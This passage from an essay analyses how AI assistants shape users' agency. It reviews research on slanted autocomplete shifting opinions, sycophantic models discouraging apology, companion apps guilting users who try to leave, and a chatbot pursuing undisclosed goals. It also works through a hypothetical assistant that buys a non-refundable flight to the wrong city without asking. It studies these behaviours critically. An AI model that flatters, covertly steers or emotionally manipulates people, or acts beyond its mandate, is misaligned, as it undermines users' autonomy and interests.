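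Bandura's idea of triadic codetermination better explains an assistant's influence on what a user chooses than his account of proxies does. The user acts through the assistant, but it is also part of the environment that influences her. A human helper can play both roles, as when a lawyer talks a client out of suing her neighbour. But an assistant is more often present at every stage, from when the user wonders what to do until she decides how well it went.

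### Options, framing and defaults

An assistant that recommends three restaurants out of two hundred has done most of the choosing before the user sees the list. She can't consider a restaurant she has never heard of, and she is unlikely to notice its absence, much as people in *Project Deal* hardly noticed when a weaker model represented them. The assistant has shaped the environment in which she chooses, and her choice may shape its next list if it learns from what she picks.

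Researchers have studied this influence closely in writing, where the options are ideas. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. When a writer paused for about two seconds, an assistant that had been set to favour one side suggested how to continue. The researchers interviewed 19 writers immediately afterwards, using a replay of each session to prompt their memories, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions.

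Suggestions often appeared before writers had finished working out their own ideas. The writers read each one, decided whether they agreed, and built on it. Essays were much more likely to cover a topic if the suggestions had raised it, even after the researchers controlled for text the writers had accepted directly. Some of this correlation may exist because the model based its suggestions on what the writers had already typed. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

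Suggestions can also change what people think. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with 1,506 people, in which a slanted assistant shifted both the opinions in participants' posts and their answers to a later survey. Mor Naaman of Cornell University worked on that study, and he and his team have since tested more contentious issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments. Those who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who did not. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

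The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions, so just reading them seems to have been enough. People sometimes come to believe what they have written, which in Bandura's terms is behaviour influencing a personal factor, but these participants had not put the assistant's words into their essays.

Defaults, the options that take effect unless someone changes them, can steer people too. When an assistant drafts a message, the draft becomes a kind of default because sending it is easier than rewriting it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, describes users who asked what to say to a romantic interest, appeared to send the reply almost word for word, and came back for the next one. Some immediately regretted sending the message and felt that it had not come from them.

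### Agreeing too readily

An assistant can also influence a user by agreeing with her. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Even when it only endorses goals she already has, it can affect which one she pursues. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend, for example, may be torn between defending herself and apologising, and hearing that she did nothing wrong could persuade her not to apologise.

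Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. The study included GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, which are now old, so current assistants may flatter users more or less.

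The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The other two experiments used imagined disputes and found larger effects. In one of them, telling participants that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference to either judgement.

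In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants trusted the flattering models more, were keener to use them again, and rated the quality of their replies 9 per cent higher. The flattering replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and were less likely to take that person's point of view into account.

These experiments show that flattery and candour have different effects. Because everyone received advice of some kind, they do not show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much came from candour making them less sure. The experiments also measured willingness to apologise, and people do not always do what they say they will.

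If the effect carries over into behaviour, it could reinforce itself. A woman who thinks she was right in a quarrel might describe it that way to the assistant, which agrees with her. She doesn't apologise, her friend becomes colder, and she takes this new grievance to the assistant. Triadic codetermination would lead us to expect this kind of loop, though Cheng and colleagues tested only single conversations.

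### A companion the user wants to keep

Most proxies are a means to something else. An AI companion may start as a way to feel less lonely but become something the user wants for its own sake. She may then stay up late because she doesn't want to disappoint it.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Each app received 200 farewells, each after four exchanges in which a language model played the user. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation to an average of 37.4 per cent of farewells, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the companion would suffer without her. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellness, never responded manipulatively.

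To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| It begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| It complains that she is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| It presses her for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
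| It describes grabbing her by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| It wants to say one more thing first | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed in the conversation when the companion had one more thing to say, and anger made people write more after each of the five manipulative replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it.

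An extra minute and a half is not much, and it is normal to ask what someone wanted to say. The experiment shows that these replies can delay a goodbye, but it does not show that they change what people want over months. They may also backfire, because in another experiment they made people more inclined to stop using the app.

### A month with Day

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) examined how people share control with a companion over time. They built a chatbot called Day, and 22 adults with an average age of 24 chatted with it for about a month, averaging nearly nine sessions and 168 messages each.

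Before each session, one language model read the participant's whole chat history and wrote a profile of her, a strategy and goals for the conversation. A second model then talked with her. For one participant, who had joked about drinking coffee she disliked, the goals included connecting the coffee to her ambitions and anxieties. Day also followed one of two general strategies, either exploring a subject in depth or changing subjects often. Most participants experienced both because the researchers switched the strategy on set dates. The researchers had not told the participants about any of this.

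In a final interview, each participant reviewed her own chats, read extracts from other people's, and then saw Day's goals and its profile of her. The researchers analysed who had exercised agency in intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation (setting limits).

| | What participants did | What Day did |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Tested its abilities and tried to choose the topic | Pursued its goals through persistent questions |
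| Execution | Changed the subject, switched language or ended the chat | Suggested activities, such as meditating |
| Adaptation | Became kinder when it seemed hurt, and copied its style | Matched their tone and recalled earlier chats |
| Delimitation | Kept some things private | Refused some requests |

Participants controlled when a chat began and ended, but Day often controlled the conversation itself. Half the participants said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, and 12 acted on its suggestions, including one who visited a bookshop with his girlfriend. Another participant wanted more control during the conversation and wanted Day to have more say over when it started and ended.

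Their reactions to Day's hidden goals varied. One participant called it "the mastermind of our conversation", while another said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works in order to vacuum. Twelve wanted settings of their own, such as a way to stop Day from probing when they were tired.

Yun and colleagues conclude that people and chatbots construct agency together, turn by turn. Their interviews show that participants felt control was shared, but they are weaker evidence of who actually steered the conversations. One participant thought the chatbot, Day, had learned not to press her, but it may only have been switched to a strategy that changed subjects often. The participants were few and mostly young, and the researchers had asked them to chat as if strangers in a coffee shop might overhear.

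### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude over about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

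Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or it might misstate her view in a public comment she asked it to draft.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user. They had a Claude model rate this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. It found moderate or severe potential of any kind in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

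The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, and no distorted value judgements. These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never go back to tell Claude. The ratings are also imprecise. In tests, more than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe.

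Users usually invited the influence by asking whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them and what they should do. They seldom argued with the answer. In separate data from people who had rated Claude's replies, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Asking for guidance is not disempowering in itself. Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from deference, such as a child's deference to a parent. By their definition, a user who follows Claude's advice is disempowered only if the advice leads her to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that do not fit her values.

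### Divided loyalty

Human advisers often serve more than one interest. For example, a broker may recommend the fund that pays her the highest commission. An AI assistant serves its maker as well as its user, and the maker decides how it behaves with everyone who uses it. In principal-agent theory, the assistant has at least two principals, and advertisers may be a third.

A user and the company that makes her assistant both benefit when she is satisfied, but satisfying her is different from serving her well. Companies train models partly on how people rate the models' replies. If people rate flattery highly, a company can end up with a flattering model without intending to. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies also have little incentive to fix this, because flattery keeps people coming back.

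The conflict in companion apps is clearest when the user wants to leave. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues think this is why the apps discourage users from leaving. Flourish fits that explanation, since it is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. But among the other five apps, the two most manipulative and the least manipulative all carried advertisements, so advertising alone does not explain the differences. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a clingy character may reflect its creator's taste rather than a company's plan.

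Users would find advertisers' influence hard to detect. The owner who saw three electric bicycles can't tell whether a manufacturer paid to include one of them. Even without advertising, as *Playing with the dials of belief* points out, people outside the major providers have little insight into how companies configure assistants or how often they change the settings. It gives the example of a change that makes assistants more soothing about politics. Such a change might calm some people's anger about policing but not other people's anger about taxes.

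A user can't remove a divided loyalty by giving clearer instructions. If she tells the assistant to ignore sponsored products, she still has to rely on the company that runs it to make sure that it does.

### Three tests of influence

One test of whether influence undermines a user's agency is whether the user would endorse the change on reflection, knowing how it came about. Influence alone can't be the test, because nearly everything people read or hear influences them. The reflection test fits Bandura's emphasis on self-reflectiveness, and it explains what went wrong for the people who sent messages Claude wrote and regretted them. It also allows for welcome influence, since someone who took up running at an assistant's suggestion may be glad of it.

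Whether a user approves of an influence can depend on when she reflects on it, however. A woman who stays up until 2 a.m. talking with an AI companion may enjoy it at the time but regret it in the morning. An influence can also change the standards she later uses to judge it. Most of the Claude users who had acted on distorted beliefs expressed no regret and continued to hold those beliefs.

The openness test is whether the assistant, or its maker, was frank about trying to influence the user and why. It is easier to apply because nobody has to work out what she really values. Day fails it, as do the slanted writing assistants. But openness does not always protect people. In Naaman's experiments, neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards helped, according to The Transmitter, and learning that advice came from an AI did not weaken the effect of flattery. A companion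 can also be open about wanting the user to stay and still pressure her, as when it describes grabbing her arm.

More encouraging evidence suggests that people are less influenced by an AI when they are aware of its possible flaws. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes an experiment in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells, and an AI gave some of them wrong advice about one type. In the second phase, those who knew that the AI could make mistakes misclassified 15 per cent of the patterns of that type, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not been told and 6 per cent for those who worked without the AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. Disclosure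 may help most when people can check the answer for themselves or know which way the adviser leans, and a label saying only that an AI wrote something does not help them do either.

The third test is whether the influence bypassed her reasoning. An assistant that explains why a bicycle is unsafe passes, because she can assess the explanation. Making her feel guilty for logging off gives her nothing to assess, so it fails the test even if she ends up enjoying the conversation.

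The writing assistants are harder to judge by this test. One suggestion, that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, gave writers a reason they could accept or reject. But they saw reasons for only one side, often before they had thought of their own. The selection of suggestions therefore bypassed their reasoning, even though each suggestion appealed to it. A strict version of the test would also rule out harmless influences, such as a calm tone that helps an anxious user think.

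Of the three tests, whether a person would endorse the influence on reflection comes closest to what matters, because agency concerns what she does with her own goals. The other two, whether the influence is hidden and whether it bypasses her reasoning, work better as warning signs, because both kinds of influence are harder for her to correct if they lead her to choices she would not want.

### Reflecting with the assistant

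The reflection test assumes that the user can step back from the influence, but she may reflect with the same assistant that influenced her. The owner might ask it, "Do I really need an electric bicycle?" Its answer could continue the same influence, and if the assistant is sycophantic, it may endorse whichever choice she already leans toward.

Long use makes the problem worse. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviews 102 studies and arranges relationships between people and AI on a spectrum from separated to merged. It suggests that people increasingly form their sense of self through AI systems as well as through their own memories. If so, someone who has talked through every important decision with an assistant for years may have no earlier values, free of the assistant's influence, to consult.

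Swarup argues that a person who can't detect attacks on her agency effectively has no agency. That is too strong, since everyone misses some attempts at influence and most people still run their lives, but it explains why detection matters. Sharma and colleagues found no distorted value judgements but warn that some may have gone undetected. Their method could detect one only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation.

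A modest requirement is that the user can sometimes reflect without the assistant. It would be unreasonable to require reflection free from all outside influence, because nobody's values are. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he knows the first idea was his. The owner could wait a week or ask a friend who cycles. Asking a second assistant is a weaker check, because it may have picked up similar biases in training.

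Researchers could test the same idea by asking people to judge a decision with their assistant's help, and again after two weeks without the assistant. If the two judgements often differed, this would suggest that the assistant was affecting how people reflected on their choices as well as what they chose.

### Friends and advisers

Friends and advisers also shape people's goals, and most people are grateful for it. A teacher may give a pupil an interest in chemistry that she would never have found alone. Friends flatter each other, pick restaurants and beg each other to stay for one more drink. It would be odd to say that a person loses her agency each time, so an assistant that influences her in the same ways should not automatically count as a threat to her agency.

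This reply is right about influence in general, but an assistant, unlike a friend, is always available. A person usually has several friends, who disagree with one another, whereas the same model may influence millions of people in the same direction. Naaman points out that 20,000 voters in Pennsylvania could decide an election. A good friend also considers what is good for the other person. She might beg someone to stay for another drink, but not if that person had an operation in the morning. The manipulative farewells appeared after only four exchanges, when the apps had almost no information about why the user was leaving.

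Companions can also support agency. One of Day's users said that ChatGPT agreed with her complaints, which made her spiral, whereas Day changed the subject and interrupted her train of thought. Other users could talk about things they would have hidden from family or classmates. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which companions reduced loneliness by making people feel heard.

The experiments on flattery also show that an assistant can be useful in a quarrel. The candid models mentioned the other person more often and were more likely to raise that person's point of view. People who used them were more willing to apologise, but liked those models less.

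## Collective and distributed agency

The assistant supplied part of the goal when the owner ended up with an electric bicycle, so perhaps the two acted together. If so, the purchase was an example of collective agency, Bandura's third mode.

### Whether a user and an assistant can be a group

Collective agency requires a common purpose, pooled abilities and a shared belief that the group can succeed. Bandura pointed out that talented people can still work poorly as a team. A group's confidence in itself is therefore more than the sum of its members' confidence in their own abilities, though it exists only in the members' minds.

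A user and an assistant can pool their abilities to write a grant application. The user knows the charity, the assistant has the funder's rules, and each revises the other's drafts.

It is harder to say that the user and the assistant share a purpose. In Bratman's account of shared intention, two people who paint a house together each intend that they paint it together, and they fit their plans to each other's. If one insists on red and the other on blue, they don't yet share an intention. An assistant can fit its plans closely to the user's. But if she loses interest and drops the application without a word, she owes the assistant no explanation, while a colleague who had spent the weekend on it would have grounds to complain.

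*Conceptualizing Agency* (2025) argues that AI systems lack the mutual understanding that people need to give each other reasons for what they do. In *Intersubjectivity is activity plus accountability*, Enfield and Sidnell (2024) define human mutual understanding as joint activity combined with accountability for one's part in it. This definition helps explain why the claim may hold even though an assistant can usually give a reason, often a sensible one, for cutting a paragraph. The assistant takes part in the activity, but it has no standing with the user to lose if its explanation is poor.

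Shared belief is the part of collective agency that most clearly fails to fit a person and an AI assistant. Bandura described two useful ways to measure a group's confidence. Researchers can ask members how well they can do their own parts, which suits a gymnastics team, whose score is the sum of separate performances. Or they can ask members how well the whole group can perform, which suits a football team. He advised against making the group agree on one answer, because forceful members may sway the rest. If an assistant flattered its user, their agreement would be worthless as a measure of confidence.

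Researchers could still ask the user how confident she is that she and the assistant can win the grant. Her answer might predict how long she keeps trying, but it would be one person's belief about a joint effort. A user and an assistant therefore don't exercise collective agency in Bandura's sense, though two people using an assistant can. Neighbours who organise a street sale share a purpose and a belief that they can achieve it, and an assistant that assigns the stalls is their proxy.

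### Acting beside a computer

People who act together may feel that they did something jointly even if they have no particular belief about what they can achieve. In *Sense of agency and intentional binding in joint action*, Obhi and Hall (2011) had one person start a movement and another join in, and then a tone sounded. Only the person who started reliably reported a feeling of agency, but both showed intentional binding equally. This happened whether the researchers had named the initiator in advance or left it to whoever moved first. Obhi and Hall suggested that people who act together automatically form a "we" identity.

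In *Sense of agency in joint action* (2011), Obhi and Hall also tested whether this happens with a computer. Each participant sat beside a person who was secretly working with the researchers, and a curtain separated them. Both acted when they chose, and a tone always followed the participant's action after 200 milliseconds. The participant then saw a colour indicating whose action had caused the tone. The colour affected participants' judgements about who had caused the tone, but they showed binding whatever the colour. When a computer replaced the other person, participants never showed binding, even when they judged that they had caused the tone. Obhi and Hall concluded that working with a computer inhibits the processes behind the feeling of agency.

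Ordinary individual binding would explain the result with the human partner without a "we", because the tone always followed the participant's own action. It is less clear why binding disappeared with a computer partner. Later experiments by Didion and colleagues suggest that it doesn't always disappear, since participants showed binding between their own key press and the computer's first response. The tasks differed, and no participants in either study worked with a conversational assistant, so the contrast between human and computer partners may not apply to such assistants.

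A feeling of joint action wouldn't establish collective agency, because people can feel control over movements they don't control. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which an experimenter stood behind a participant and reached through the sleeves of the participant's smock. Participants felt some control over the experimenter's arms, especially if they heard an instruction announcing each movement first.

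### Measuring a model's influence on a conversation

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues made an early attempt to measure a language model's agency from what the model said. They recruited 33 interior designers and paired them to choose a chair for a room by text chat. After each of the 83 conversations, the designers said who had influenced each part of the chair, such as its colour or legs. If a designer had mostly decided a part herself, the researchers counted her as having high agency over it.

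Annotators also rated four features adapted from Bandura. Intentionality meant stating a clear preference, and motivation meant giving reasons for it. Self-efficacy meant holding to the preference for several turns after the other designer objected, and self-regulation meant changing the preference or compromising. Of the four, intentionality had the strongest effect on agency. Designers who were dissatisfied with a part of the chair had low agency over it in 43 per cent of cases and high agency in 26 per cent.

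The researchers then had six language models discuss chairs with one another. GPT-4 scored highest, at 1.11 on a scale from 0 to 2, and Guanaco lowest, at 0.91. An automatic classifier assigned these scores, and it was only moderately accurate (it scored 57 on a measure where guessing would get about 33). The researchers also instructed each model to believe in its preferences whatever the human preferred, so a high score partly reflected how well the model followed an instruction to be assertive.

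The models are now obsolete, and the method measures influence on a conversation, a small part of what Bandura meant by agency. One finding about the human designers is still useful. They held out for a preference, or offered a compromise, most often over parts of the chair that both had shaped. An assistant that always gives way may therefore make the result less of a joint product, even if the user enjoys the conversation more.

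### Dividing an action into parts

Even if a user and an assistant aren't a group, they may divide the elements of agency between them. Enfield (2017), in *Distributed Agency*, a collection he edited with Paul Kockelman, identifies these elements as intentionality, causality, flexibility and accountability. Different people and things can supply them at different times and places. The heading of the book's opening part describes agency as "flexible and accountable causality". Flexibility includes control over what to do and how, and accountability means that others can hold someone to account for what they do.

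Enfield (2007), in *Comment on 'Agency'*, compares agency with the grammatical subject. Linguists showed that the subject, which once looked like a single thing, is a cluster of properties that some languages spread across different parts of a clause. Similarly, one person may choose an action, another perform it and a third have to apologise for it.

Ordinary requests already divide agency like this. Enfield notes in *Human agency and the infrastructure for requests* (2014) that the person with a goal need not be the one who acts on it. Someone who says "pass the salt" decides what should happen and usually remains responsible for it, while someone else carries it out.

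*Social Agency and Grammar* (Rossi and Zinken, 2017) shows that Italian and Polish speakers often say "it is necessary" to do something without saying who should do it. In one recording, two men need a ladle that is in a dirty pot. Remo says it would be necessary to wash it and walks away from the sink. Michele asks whether Remo wants to do it, Remo says he has something else to do, and Michele is left to do the washing.

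A user who says "we still need flights for the wedding" has likewise not said who should book them. Her husband might offer to do it, or ask whether she meant him to. An assistant that buys the tickets at once has treated a statement of need as authorization to buy.

Institutions divide actions over longer periods. *Agency in State Agencies* (2017) follows the steps of bureaucratic work and finds that agency belongs to individuals at some points and to the collective at others. A company that makes an AI assistant probably works similarly. For example, one engineer proposes a setting, a team approves it, and customers know it only as the company's decision.

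### Telling what happened

People also divide up agency after the event. *Disrupting Agents, Distributing Agency* (Zuckerman, 2017) studies men gambling on pétanque, a game like lawn bowls, in Luang Prabang, Laos. As a player called Bii began his shot, a spectator walked onto the court and screamed. Bii missed and glared at him, and two onlookers mimed Bii flinching. Zuckerman watched his recording repeatedly and could see no flinch. The scream may well have spoiled the shot, but nobody can know whether Bii would otherwise have made it.

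In another game, a player called Taa missed a shot while his opponent Phuumii was heckling him. Taa kept his eyes on the balls, complained to nobody in particular and hit the target with his next shot, though Phuumii was still shouting. By ignoring the heckling, Taa treated the miss as his own doing, which denied Phuumii any credit for it.

Zuckerman concludes that people distribute agency by how they react to events and describe them, and so treats "distributed" more as a verb than as an adjective. Some people are better able to get their version accepted. Taa's version was more convincing because his second shot went in. In court, a lawyer's training or a projector can help. At the trial of the police officers who beat Rodney King, the defence used the video of the beating to present King as the one in control.

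The company that provides an AI assistant usually has the advantage in describing who made a choice, because it keeps the records and designs the assistant that explains them to the user. "The fare you asked for was non-refundable" and "I chose a non-refundable fare" can describe the same purchase, but the first makes it sound like the user's choice.

Zuckerman is right that such accounts have consequences, but they don't settle everything. Nobody can replay Bii's shot without the scream, but a company can often give its model the same instruction many times, with and without a particular setting, and see how often the mistake recurs. The results would be evidence about what caused the mistake, regardless of whose account is more persuasive.

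### Latour's broader view

The French sociologist Bruno Latour went further in his 2005 book on actor-network theory, counting as an actor anything that makes a difference to what happens. A speed bump counts because drivers slow down for it. In an online purchase, the checkout page, the fare rule and the assistant would count too.

Latour wanted sociologists to stop assuming in advance that only people and social forces matter, though he didn't claim that objects such as speed bumps have intentions. This is good advice for anyone investigating an assistant's mistake, because a box that the website ticks by default may have affected the outcome more than anything the user typed.

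Critics object that the approach hides human power by treating people and objects alike. A council decided where to put the speed bump, and drivers can petition it to remove the bump. A defender of Latour could correctly answer that tracing the connections would lead back to the council, but the definition alone doesn't show that the council, unlike the bump, could have chosen differently.

Di Paolo and colleagues (2023) limit the agency of things in a different way, starting from the view that a system's organisation must meet certain minimal conditions for it to count as an agent. A speed bump presumably does not meet them. People dispute whether an AI assistant does, but they can investigate its part in a mistake without settling that question.

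### The wrong flight

Suppose a woman in Chicago tells her assistant, "Book me the cheapest flight to Portland on the 14th," for her niece's wedding. The wedding is in Portland, Maine, and the assistant could have found this in the invitation in her email, but it buys a non-refundable ticket to Portland, Oregon. The developer's default setting lets it make purchases under $300 without asking her. US airlines generally allow free cancellation for 24 hours if the passenger books at least a week ahead, but she doesn't open the confirmation until the third day.

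| | Who planned? | Who executed? | Who could have prevented it? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | She chose the trip, the date and the aim of saving money | She gave the instruction | She could have named the state or read the confirmation sooner | She loses the fare unless someone refunds it, and explains any absence to her niece |
| Assistant | It chose the city, flight and fare | It bought the ticket | It could have checked the invitation or asked | It can report what it did, but cannot compensate her |
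| Developer | It chose the $300 default | It ran the service | It could have required approval for non-refundable purchases | It should correct the default, and has a strong case for refunding her |
| Airline | It set the fare rules | It took the money and issued the ticket | It had no sign that anything was wrong | It must honour its own terms |

Three of the four could have prevented the mistake, some more easily than others. The user would have had to foresee that her assistant might misread a name that was clear to her family. She was careless not to look at the confirmation for three days, but she had presumably delegated the booking so that she wouldn't have to think about it. The developer could have prevented this mistake, and many like it, by changing one setting, so it should probably bear most of the cost, whatever its terms of service say.

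Small changes to the story would alter this judgement. If she had typed "Portland, Oregon" by mistake, the assistant would have followed its mandate, though a helpful one might have noticed the invitation. If she had typed "Portland, Maine", her first mistake would have been ignoring the confirmation. If the developer had already received a hundred complaints about confused cities, the error would have been foreseeable.

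The last column also combines several duties. The developer can refund the fare and correct the default, but its apology to the niece on her aunt's behalf wouldn't mean much.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", where nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm a machine causes. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that its maker never specified and its operator can't foresee, so it would be unfair to blame either of them, and the machine can't take the blame itself.

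The flight only seems to fit. Although no engineer wrote a rule that sends wedding guests to Oregon, the developer could foresee that an assistant buying thousands of tickets would sometimes choose the wrong city, and it could limit the damage. It didn't need to foresee this particular booking. Similarly, the owner of an aggressive dog is responsible for leaving the gate open, even without knowing whom the dog will bite.

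In another reply, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that machines such as self-driving cars act in collaboration with the people who supervise them, and that responsibility lies with the people who can monitor and change how the machines behave. This argument works best when people actually supervise the machine. The woman in Chicago could withdraw the assistant's permission to buy things, but only the developer could change how it handles ambiguous names. John Danaher has welcomed some responsibility gaps because they can spare people the burden of tragic choices, but a wasted air fare involves no such choice, and a gap here would mostly save the developer money.

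Matthias's argument is stronger for blame than for compensation. Perhaps nobody deserves much blame if the developer tested the assistant carefully and it still made a rare mistake. The law can still make someone pay, as it does when it holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness.

An apparent gap in responsibility may also be convenient for the people involved, because it encourages a diffusion of responsibility until, as Bandura put it in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, "no one bears responsibility". The user could say that the assistant chose the flight, the developer could say that the user accepted the settings, and the airline could say that it only sold the ticket. All three statements are true, but they don't show that nobody was responsible.

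### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of the opposite mistake, placing too much responsibility on one person. She calls this a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and its makers.

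One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and they responded wrongly. They received much of the public blame, although years of relying on automation had helped leave them unprepared.

The idea can also excuse too much, because the nearest person sometimes did have control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The case resembles a moral crumple zone in that prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, although the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. But investigators also found that the driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone when her job was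 to watch the road. Her failure doesn't excuse Uber's, and each can bear part of the responsibility for the death.

A person who supervises a system should answer for failing to stop it only if she had the information, time and power to do so. In the flight case, the developer might respond to complaints by adding a final screen that shows "PDX, 14th, $212" and a button marked "approve". If the user pressed it, the company could say she had agreed to Oregon. But many people don't know that PDX is the airport code for Portland, Oregon, and people who only approve an automated decision tend to feel they had less part in it. A screen that showed "Portland, Oregon, but your invitation gives an address in Maine" would give her a fair chance to catch the mistake. If she pressed the button anyway, she would have much less to complain about.

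### What the distributed view adds and what it loses

Bandura's three modes describe how people get what they want, so they have no obvious place for the developer. The developer had no interest in whether she went to Maine, but its default setting helped send her to Oregon. Bandura could explain this influence by treating the developer as part of the user's environment, but "environment" poorly describes a company that chose the setting and may owe a refund. The distributed view treats the developer as a participant with a share of the control and a duty to answer for its part.

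The distributed view also applies more easily to assistants that act without being asked. If the assistant had booked the flight after reading the invitation, it would be doubtful whether the user had exercised proxy agency. But an investigator could still work out who planned the trip, who bought the ticket and who could have stopped the purchase.

However, dividing an action into parts, as the table does, doesn't explain why people delegate or whether they will do so again. Bandura's theory suggests looking at people's confidence. After the wrong flight, the woman may have less confidence in her assistant, and perhaps less in her own ability to instruct it. She may book the next trip herself, or decide that the time she saves by delegating is worth an occasional mistake.

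The more serious problem is that the table lists the person whose life it is as just one of four contributors to a faulty transaction, when the trip had a point only because she wanted to see her niece married. Even if the assistant had booked the right flight, dividing agency equally among the four would miss what mattered, which is that she got where she wanted to go. An analysis based on proxy agency starts with her purpose and judges the helper against it. The distributed view is better for finding out who should fix the default, but it can't replace Bandura's question of whether the arrangement gave her more influence over her own life.
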